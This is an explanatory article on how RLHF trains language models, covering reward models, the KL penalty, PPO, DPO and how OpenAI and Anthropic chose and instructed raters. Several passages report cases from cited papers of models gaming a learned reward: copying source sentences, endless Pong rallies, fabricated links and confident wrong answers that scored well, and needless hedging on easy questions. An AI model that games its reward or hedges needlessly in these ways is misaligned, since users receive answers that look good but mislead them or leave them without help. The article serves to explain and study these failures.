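# What RLHF trains a language model to do: the immediate objective set by human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness

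## What is RLHF, and in what sense is its objective local?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In its best-known use, people compare a language model's responses to the same request. A second network learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score, and training then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and for ChatGPT later that year, and other developers of chat assistants use it too. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between training on worked examples and a newer kind of training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

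Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm changes the program so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. For a board game, the programmer can define the reward as one for a win and zero for a loss. RLHF is meant for tasks like writing a letter of condolence, where nobody can write down a formula for a good letter but most people can tell which of two is better.

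### One prompt through the stages

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, give some invented examples of what OpenAI's customers typed. One is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose that this request, or prompt, goes through every stage of training. (In practice each stage has its own collection of prompts.)

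Training starts from a network that has learned one task, predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. It learned this from a huge body of text, most of it from the internet, and it can produce whole pages by adding one token after another. But nothing in this training marks a request as something to answer. On a web page, the career prompt might appear in a list of writing exercises, and then the most likely continuation is another exercise. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, for a story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. They picked the prompt to show a contrast, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed in this way. The cause is general, though, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following an instruction.

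The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations. A contractor reads the career prompt and writes a good answer, say five suggestions with a sentence on each. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The network still learns to predict the next token, but the text is now a request followed by a decent answer, and afterwards the network responds like an assistant. But this kind of training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

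So the developer turns to comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the career prompt. Perhaps one proposes a mentor, a course and a sabbatical, another is vaguer but kinder, and another stops after four ideas. A rater, meaning any person who judges responses for training, ranks them. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, and a comparison records one pair: the prompt, the two responses, and which one the rater chose.

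These records train the reward model, which is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of a next token. Training adjusts the model until it tends to score the chosen response in a pair higher than the other. It can then score responses that no person has read.

In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, gets the career prompt again and generates a new answer. The reward model scores the answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage, so the raters' judgments affected it only through the reward model.

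Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in about 85% of cases, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters who had supplied none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually repeat these stages, collecting new comparisons and replacing the reward model as the policy changes.

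### Where the method came from

Training programs on human ratings predates language models, and the version that led to today's assistants began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. With 700 comparisons per task, their simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. A simulated hopping robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour, although nobody had a reward formula for a backflip. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, then combined comparisons with expert demonstrations, and language-model training kept that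 combination.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train GPT-2 to continue a story in a happier or more vivid style. Training it to summarize took 60,000 comparisons, and the summaries were odd, in large part because of the raters. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues kept in closer touch with their raters and got better results. Raters preferred their model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations.

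The phrase "helpful, honest, and harmless" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They chose the three words for being "simple and memorable" but admitted that they are also "subtle and ambiguous". By their definition, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for missing details, and suggests another approach when the request is ill-informed. An honest one gives accurate information, including about its own abilities, with the right degree of confidence. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination and refuses to aid dangerous acts. They considered adding "handleable", meaning responsive to correction. They also expected the three criteria to conflict, and held that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for how the words are defined.

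Two 2022 projects used the formula. The InstructGPT project judged its models by it. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers converse with a model and choose between two responses at every turn. They collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mostly let the crowdworkers decide what those words meant. They didn't collect one for honesty because they suspected that methods other than pure human feedback would work better for it.

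### Why the objective is local

The learning problem changed when RLHF moved from robots to chatbots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation in which the next action takes place. In Lambert's thermostat example, switching on the heater warms the room, so the next decision is about a warmer room. The same was true of the backflipping robot. People judged it on clips of a second or two, but training raised the sum of predicted rewards over a long run of behaviour, so it could favour a crouch because of the jump that followed.

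InstructGPT's training environment presents a prompt, takes one response, gives one reward and ends the episode. An episode is the stretch of behaviour that receives one reward, which here is a single response. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", a term that goes back to the slot machine, where each pull has its own payout. The next prompt comes from a list drawn up beforehand, so the response just given has no influence on it.

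In the career example, the policy generates five ideas, the reward model scores them, the parameters shift a little, and training moves on to a request for a short story about a bear. If a real user acts on the third idea and asks for a transfer, that user may be happier a week later or may have fallen out with the boss, but neither outcome affects the reward. The objective is local in the sense that training raises a quantity attached to each response on its own, regardless of any longer-term goals the developer, user or model may have.

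RLHF's objective is local to a single response. The score covers the whole response, and implementations usually give late tokens the same weight as early ones, so an opening sentence gets credit for the ending it leads to. RLHF therefore optimizes over a longer span than next-token prediction, where every token has its own target. The prompt can include several turns of conversation, as it could in Anthropic's data, where a crowdworker choosing at the fourth turn knew how the first three had gone. The reward still came from a score at the end of one response. Developers can treat a whole conversation as one longer episode, as Lambert notes, though the standard set-up does not.

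A response's consequences can affect the reward only if raters try to predict them. A rater may read the advice to ask for a transfer, think it would go badly, and choose the other response. If enough raters do this, the reward model will learn to give such advice lower scores. The reward can therefore reflect raters' forecasts, but the raters never find out what happens. These forecasts are also hard to make. Ouyang and colleagues at first had raters mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this took too much speculation about how people would end up using the text. Their raters did not know in what setting a response would appear, and had not written most of the prompts.

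### Four things that are easy to confuse

RLHF involves at least four distinct things: what the developer wants, what raters choose, what the reward model scores highly, and what the trained model itself pursues. Each can differ from the one before it, and the early RLHF papers contain examples. People often say that RLHF trains a model "to be helpful", "to please people" or "to maximise reward", and treat these descriptions as equivalent when they are not.

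Developers usually have a broad goal. In an appendix, Askell and colleagues describe a helpful assistant as one that always tries to do what is in people's best interests. Raters supply something much narrower, a choice between texts based on reading them. A 2019 summarisation experiment shows how far apart the two can be. Ziegler and colleagues told their raters to penalise inaccuracy but gave no instruction about copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time for news articles, yet raters preferred its news summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases. The researchers saw a "mismatch" between the quality they had in mind and what the raters were evaluating, and suspected that some raters checked for copying because it was quick. The raters' preference had some justification, since the researchers found 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared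 with 19 of 30 from a model trained on demonstrations.

The reward model can be wrong even when every comparison it learns from is correct. Christiano and colleagues tested this by replacing the human with a program that always picked the clip with the higher game score. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what the score measured. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points without ever winning any, and played endless identical rallies.

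The source of a fault is harder to trace with real raters. One of Anthropic's reward models gave a far higher score to a fluent account of US presidential elections that had the wrong number of electors than to a plain admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suggest that this happened because people had written both texts, while the reward model had been trained only on the output of language models. They may be right, but crowdworkers might also have picked the fluent answer themselves.

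Training then optimizes the policy for whatever reward it receives, and the researchers' intentions and the raters' judgments affect the outcome only through that number. During the 2019 work, a bug reversed the sign of the reward and also the sign of the penalty that keeps the text natural, so the policy went on producing fluent English while it moved towards whatever raters liked least. Ziegler and colleagues had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

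Training uses the score to adjust the model's parameters, which makes some responses more likely than others. This alone does not determine what the trained model aims at, if it aims at anything. For example, a model might give sound career advice because it responds to what would benefit the reader, because it reproduces the kinds of phrases raters have liked, or because it seeks approval for its own sake. Models of all three kinds could earn the same reward on the training prompts.

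## How do comparisons become a score that training raises?

The reward is a number, but the training data contain only choices between responses. To turn these choices into scores, developers assume a formula for how people choose, then look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A second formula sets how far training should move the policy to raise those scores.

### From choices to scores

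The formula for choices comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each response to a prompt has a score, r, and the chance that a rater picks response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With equal scores the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. Chess's Elo ratings use the same curve with a smaller unit, and Bai and colleagues convert one point of reward into about 174 Elo points.

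The reward model produces r. For every comparison, its training computes a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a rater chose the first of two answers to the career prompt. If the reward model already scores that answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. If the two scores are level, the loss is 0.69, and if the chosen answer is 2 points behind, it is 2.13. Training pushes on the two scores in proportion to the probability the reward model gave to the rater choosing the other answer, which is 12%, 50% and 88% in these three cases.

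Raters often disagree, and how they split determines the best gap between two answers' scores. If 73 of 100 raters prefer the first answer, the total loss is smallest when its score is about 1 higher than the second's. If all 100 prefer it, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so training would keep pushing the scores apart for as long as it ran. Real datasets seldom contain the same pair many times, so the network has to estimate the gap from similar pairs. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their reward models on the comparisons only once, to keep them from fitting accidents of the data.

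Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's rankings into pairs of answers and dropped ties. Four ranked answers yield up to 6 pairs and nine yield up to 36, so a single answer could appear in as many as eight comparisons. When they shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses solved the problem. It also saved computation, because the network had to process each answer only once.

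### Why only differences in score carry meaning

Adding 10 to the score of every answer to the career prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predicted choices and the loss stay the same too. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) point out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If some career advice scores 3 and a story about a bear scores 1, that doesn't show that the advice is better, since no rater compared the two.

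A high score doesn't show that an answer is good. The comparison data have no option for "neither is acceptable", so if both answers contain invented facts, training still raises the score of the one the rater picks.

Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on a common set of responses so that they could compare several reward models. The choice doesn't change the next stage's goal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions have the same best policy if they differ only by a constant for each prompt.

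The size of a gap is another matter. It corresponds to a definite probability, and one can check that probability against what raters do.

### How well the scores predict choices

Bai and colleagues made this check on comparisons they had kept out of training. They plotted how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scored response at each size of score gap, alongside the logistic curve. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely, so where the formula gave 88%, crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scored response close to 88% of the time. A model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly under-confident, meaning that crowdworkers chose the higher-scored response a little more often than the formula predicted.

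A reward model can be well calibrated in this sense and still make many wrong predictions, as long as it assigns small gaps to the pairs it gets wrong. The final reward model Anthropic trained picked the same response as the crowdworker in 74% of comparisons between responses from Anthropic's earliest assistant. Agreement was 70% for responses that an earlier reward model had selected as the best of several and 67% for responses from RLHF-trained models, since better responses are harder to tell apart. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 72.4% agreement with raters whose choices the reward model had learned from and 69.6% with other raters. Their raters agreed with each other about as often. Between a quarter and a third of individual choices therefore go against the score.

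The calibration result also covers only the kinds of response that were in the data. When crowdworkers later compared Anthropic's policy at different points in its training, the scores had clearly overestimated how much they would prefer the later versions. Some of this was due to over-optimisation, but much of it arose because the test conversations differed from those in training. During training the policy wrote one response at the end of an existing conversation, whereas in the test the competing models wrote all of the assistant's turns.

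### What the policy maximises

Given a reward model, the simplest aim would be to make the average score as high as possible. The best policy would then give the top-scoring response to each prompt every time. This is risky, because the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and it would also make the assistant very repetitive. The penalty on drift reduces both problems. It compares the policy with the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it was when RLHF began:

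objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference model's probability for it. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model rarely gave. The number β sets how heavily the score penalises this divergence.

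InstructGPT's full objective had a third term, which did not depend on human ratings. RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues also trained it on next-token prediction using GPT-3's original training text.

A small example shows what the KL penalty does. Imagine that only three answers to the career prompt are possible: a vague list of ideas, a more specific list, and a specific list that opens by asking what went wrong. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The policy that maximises the objective has a simple form:

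optimal probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, multiplying the three reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39 gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Their sum, Z, is 1.75, and dividing each number by 1.75 gives the fourth column of the table.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
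|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague list | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Specific list | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Specific list with a question | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

With β = 1, the vague list is still the most common answer, although it has the lowest reward. A policy that always gave the third answer would get a reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference model would be about 3, so its objective would be about −1. The unchanged reference model does better, with an objective of 0.35. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.81 and a divergence penalty of 0.25, so its objective is 0.56. Halving β gives the third answer, the best one, more than half of the probability. Doubling all the rewards would have the same effect on the policy, because the formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β.

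To see why this policy is the best one, write p for any policy, p₀ for the reference model and q for the policy in the formula. Taking logarithms in the formula and rearranging gives the reward of any response:

r = β log(q / p₀) + β log Z

Now put this expression in place of the reward in the objective, which is the average of r − β log(p / p₀) over the policy's responses. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

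objective = β log Z − β × KL(p, q)

The policy does not affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when p equals q.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer the specific list to the vague one by odds of 2.72 to 1. The optimal policy's odds between the two lists are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the multiplier is the raters' odds, and with β = 0.5 it is their square. Any β below 1 therefore shifts the policy further toward the specific list than the raters' odds alone would.

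Developers set β far below 1. For InstructGPT it was 0.02, which raises the odds implied by the raters' split to the fiftieth power. If raters split 51 to 49 between two answers, the optimal policy would multiply the odds in favour of the first by about seven. If they split 73 to 27, it would almost never give the second answer.

Anthropic's coefficient was smaller still, at 0.001. Bai and colleagues report that the divergence typically stayed below 100 during training, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 points of reward. When two responses differ by 0.1 points, raters choose the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and might be unnecessary. In practice, the objective in that project was almost entirely the reward model's score. The policy presumably stayed near its starting point because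 of the small training steps and the decision about when to stop.

How much the penalty matters depends on where the reward comes from. In *Lecture 3* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls it critical when the reward is a learned model of human judgement, because the policy will exploit the model's errors. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers often reduce the penalty or drop it.

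The optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it can make a rare response common, but a response with zero probability stays at zero. This suggests that RLHF selects among things the model could already write. Bai and colleagues ask whether RLHF teaches new skills or concentrates the model on a part of its existing behaviour, and suspect that the question may be ill-defined. A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so it is hard to distinguish a new skill from a very rare old one.

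### How PPO approaches the optimum

Nobody can compute the optimum directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response and there are far too many to list, even for a short answer. Training has to work from samples instead. InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 models were trained this way, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

In each round of InstructGPT's training, the policy generated 512 responses and the reward model scored them. PPO then changed the policy's parameters in eight small steps. Training ran for 500 rounds, in which each prompt appeared about eight times.

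The basic rule is to make a token more likely if things went better than expected after the policy chose it, and less likely if they went worse. RL researchers call the difference between the outcome and the expectation the advantage. A score of 1 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0 and poor on one where it usually gets 2. Subtracting the expected score accounts for this, and also removes the arbitrary overall level of the scores, which comparisons don't determine. The subtraction makes the update less noisy and, as Lambert shows, doesn't change its average direction.

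PPO adds a limit on the size of each change to the policy. InstructGPT set this limit at 20%. Once a token's probability has moved 20% from its value when the policy generated the response, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no gain. The KL penalty also holds the policy back, but it does so by comparing the policy with the frozen reference model. PPO's limit compares the policy with itself a few steps earlier, so the policy can stay within the limit in every round and still end up far from where it began.

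A response may contain several hundred tokens but gets only one score, which leaves open which tokens deserve the credit. According to Lambert, the score is usually assigned at the last token. The KL penalty is applied at every token, as β times the logarithm of that token's probability ratio. Because the logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, these penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response.

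PPO trains another network, called the value function, to spread the final score over the earlier tokens. It predicts how much reward is still to come, given the prompt and the response so far. Suppose it predicts 1.2 after three ideas for the tired employee. The policy then writes a fourth idea, to resign tomorrow without notice, and the prediction falls to 0.5. The drop of 0.7 counts against the tokens in the fourth idea. PPO implementations usually blend these step-by-step changes with the response's final score.

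The value function learned from the scores of many whole responses that texts with a passage like the fourth idea tend to score lower. No rater marked that idea as bad, so the value function may be wrong about which passage lowered the score. REINFORCE and GRPO, two simpler alternatives to PPO, can treat the entire response as one action instead of dividing credit among its parts. Every token in a well-scored answer then becomes more likely, including those in a bad sentence. The bad sentence becomes rarer only because, over many samples, answers that contain it score lower than answers that don't.

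PPO usually leaves the policy short of the optimum. The evidence comes from work on a method that does without PPO.

### The same target without a reward model

PPO needs four large networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the policy and the reference model. It relies on the rearranged formula above, in which the reward of a response equals β log(q / p₀) + β log Z, so knowing the best policy for a given reward is enough to recover the reward.

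For the three answers, with β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Dividing each by its reference probability and taking the logarithm gives −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by 0.56, which doesn't matter because only the differences between rewards affect the comparisons.

The awkward quantity Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. And the Bradley-Terry formula uses nothing but the difference. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore write the reward model's loss with the policy in place of the reward model:

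loss = −log σ(β log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)))

Training on this loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. This effect is strongest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. The loss has no separate KL penalty because its comparison with the reference model already contains it, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes.

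In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues replaced the human rater with a program that measures how positive a text is, so they knew the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference model, even when PPO used the true reward instead of a learned one. Both methods have the same optimum, so PPO must have stopped short of it.

With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, while PPO's beat them 57% of the time. People who compared the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. These were early tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and the comparison with PPO was patchy. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the only PPO-trained model tested did no better than a model without such training.

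PPO and DPO have the same objective in theory, but they learn from different responses. PPO continually generates new responses, which the reward model scores. DPO in its original form uses only the pairs in the dataset. Its loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses in a pair change relative to each other, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses that no rater has compared.

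With DPO, a model can be trained on preferences without any network ever computing a reward score, so "reward" in RLHF does not always refer to an explicit score. The objective is still local, since each term in the loss compares two responses to one prompt, and it still comes from raters' choices.

### What the mathematics assumes

All of these results depend on the Bradley-Terry formula, which is accurate only if people choose in a particular way.

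The formula uses one scale for all raters and has no variable for who made each choice, so it treats a lasting difference between two groups the same as random variation within one. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer blunt career advice and 40% always prefer gentle advice. The reward model will score blunt advice about 0.4 points higher for everyone. If the reference model gave both kinds equally often, then with β = 0.1 the optimal policy would give blunt advice 98% of the time.

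The formula also requires choices to depend only on the score gap, which rules out cycles. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce this. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

Even without cycles, adding gaps together may give a wrong prediction. If A is 2 points above B and B is 2 points above C, then A is 4 points above C, and by the formula raters should choose A over C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected the true figure to be lower, and gave this as one possible reason their scores had overestimated crowdworkers' later preferences.

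A large gap means that raters' choices are predictable, but the choice may not be important. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, almost everyone will pick the other, and the gap will be large. If one answer contains a dangerous error that raters can't see, they will split evenly and the gap will be zero. Anthropic's crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues used this only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

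The score also doesn't record how much evidence supports it. A gap of 1 between two responses' scores has the same effect on the policy whether it is based on thousands of similar comparisons or is little more than a guess. Chi and colleagues call this a major caveat of standard RLHF. For a fixed dataset, they describe a remedy that biases the estimated rewards downwards, so that the policy gains less from responses the data barely cover.

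Lambert makes a more general criticism in *Lecture 8* of the same course. The usual justification for representing preferences by a single number is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which applies to people whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Raters' preferences change over time and with how a question is framed, and they mix many qualities, such as accuracy, tone and length, that have no common unit.

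Anthropic's calibration result is some evidence on the other side, since the logistic curve did describe how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scored response. But the test averaged over thousands of different comparisons. A prediction of 60% counts as correct whether each rater would choose the first answer six times out of ten, or six raters in ten would always choose it and the other four never would.

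## Who judges the responses, and what are they told to reward?

A few dozen people supplied most of the judgements used to train OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 assistants. OpenAI used about 40 contractors. Anthropic used a larger pool of crowdworkers, but early on about 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The two companies chose their raters differently and gave them different guidance.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their raters

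OpenAI tested applicants by having them flag text that might upset people, rank responses to the same prompt, and write answers to delicate requests. Ouyang and colleagues had done the flagging and ranking themselves, and looked for applicants who agreed with them about 75% of the time or more. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked applicants to name the cultural groups whose sensitivities they felt able to recognise. During the project, contractors could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

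Anthropic recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, and others through the freelance site Upwork. Bai and colleagues read samples of the conversations and chose about 30 regular workers who wrote well on varied topics, guessing that such people would also judge well. The researchers did not select workers for agreeing with them. They tried having crowdworkers review each other's conversations, but workers who raised harder subjects often got lower agreement scores, so agreement was a poor measure of quality.

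Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the requests themselves, so they knew what they were asking for. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to customers' requests and had to guess what the customers wanted. They marked about 8% of the requests as ambiguous.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors | About 30 regulars and a larger occasional pool |
| Selection | Test that included agreement with researchers | Spot checks of writing |
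| Source of prompts | Mostly customers | The raters |
| Data | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses to 33,207 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons |
| Measured agreement | 72.6% between raters | About 63% between researchers and raters |

Customers supplied about 27,000 of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts, and contractors wrote the rest. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an email, and about 96% of the whole dataset was in English. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Anthropic's data contain about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the worse response. Anthropic has released data from the project as HH-RLHF.

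### What they asked raters to reward

OpenAI told the contractors who ranked responses for training to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, then reversed that order for the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say the second order reflects what they really cared about. Training for it would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They left that for later because customers' applications carried different risks and the model might learn to refuse innocent requests too.

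Suppose one answer to the career prompt has five lively ideas and an invented statistic, and another has four duller ideas and no mistakes. A contractor following the training rule could reasonably choose the first, but one following the evaluation rule should usually choose the second. The reward model learned only from choices made under the training rule, yet raters using the evaluation rule preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin. The two rules probably lead to the same choice for most ordinary requests.

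Under the evaluation instructions, a helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, avoids rambling, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful response corrects the false premise, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading. Raters may prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless response only if it is much more helpful and doesn't concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they are told to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

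Instructions can also have unintended effects. OpenAI told raters to reward "epistemic humility", a willingness to admit uncertainty. InstructGPT then hedged on easy questions. For example, it said there was no way to accurately predict what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction partly caused this, though they did not test it by training a model without the instruction.

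Bai and colleagues left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" mostly to their crowdworkers, but did give them some specific guidance. They told them that "lying isn't helpful" and asked for the more helpful and honest response. A linked page of advice asked them to fact-check specific claims and to view any web link "with great suspicion", because the assistant had no internet access and often made up links. In one worked example, a user with a cat and a new dog asks how to introduce them. A response that invented a figure of 70% was bad, as was one in which the assistant claimed to have a son, Cody, and passed on his tips. A great response recommended a slow, controlled introduction and seeing a professional if serious problems arose.

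Crowdworkers nevertheless often preferred responses with dead links. Bai and colleagues had not expected them to do much fact-checking, and workers on Mechanical Turk were paid per task, which encouraged speed. A reward model learns only from the workers' choices, without access to their instructions. If workers don't click the links, a fabricated one looks as helpful as a real one, and either may raise the score.

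Much less of this is public for newer models. Developers now buy much of their preference data from specialist vendors, and Lambert says the instructions the two sides agree on are normally never seen outside the lab. He says a typical contract costs about $500,000 and runs in batches, and that buyers throw away much of the early data while they work out what to ask for. OpenAI published its full instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and Lambert hosts a recovered copy. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but outsiders can't check how closely the raters' choices or the trained models match it.

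### What agreement rates mean for a reward model

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test does not seem to explain the consistency. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation work, the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs, so these rates are far from consensus. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach may be above 73%, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If, on every pair, 84% of raters favour the same response, two raters picked at random agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a rater's choice 84% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on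 the rest, two raters still agree about 73% of the time, but no model can predict more than about 73% of their choices.

These two cases are the extremes, so the ceiling on the accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model was somewhere between 73% and 84%. The model reached 72.4%, which might be less than one point below its ceiling or more than ten. To find out, OpenAI would have needed several raters to judge each pair, but to save money it assigned most pairs to only one contractor each.

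Anthropic's figure of 63% measures how often researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 320 comparisons. Crowdworkers would reach that rate if they made the same choice as the researchers for the same reasons in about a quarter of the pairs and guessed in the rest. Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was unusually hard. They also report that their largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' choices.

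Averaging can explain this. If 25 people judge a pair independently and each has a 63% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 91% of the time. A reward model trained on many similar comparisons gets some of the same benefit, because random mistakes tend to cancel out.

Mistakes that raters share do not cancel out. If most crowdworkers are impressed by a link they haven't opened, more comparisons will only strengthen the reward model's tendency to score links highly. Raters can therefore agree closely and still be wrong. Selecting raters who agree with the researchers, as OpenAI did, has a similar limit, because those raters are likely to share the researchers' blind spots as well as their good judgement.

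### Whose judgement the model learns

Nineteen of InstructGPT's contractors answered a demographic survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. Of the 28 regular Anthropic crowdworkers who answered a similar survey, 19 were white and none was over 54.

Ouyang and colleagues point out that the result was shaped not only by the contractors but also by researchers, who wrote the instructions and ruled on hard cases, and by customers, who decided which prompts there were to judge. They describe InstructGPT as fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and do not claim that this was the right group.

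Which group rates the responses matters more for some questions than for others. Raters from any group can check whether a list has five items. But *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one.

Developers can study such differences only if they know who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, links the ratings of 1,500 people to detailed profiles. It includes samples that match the census in Britain and the United States, and it focuses on subjects where people's values conflict.

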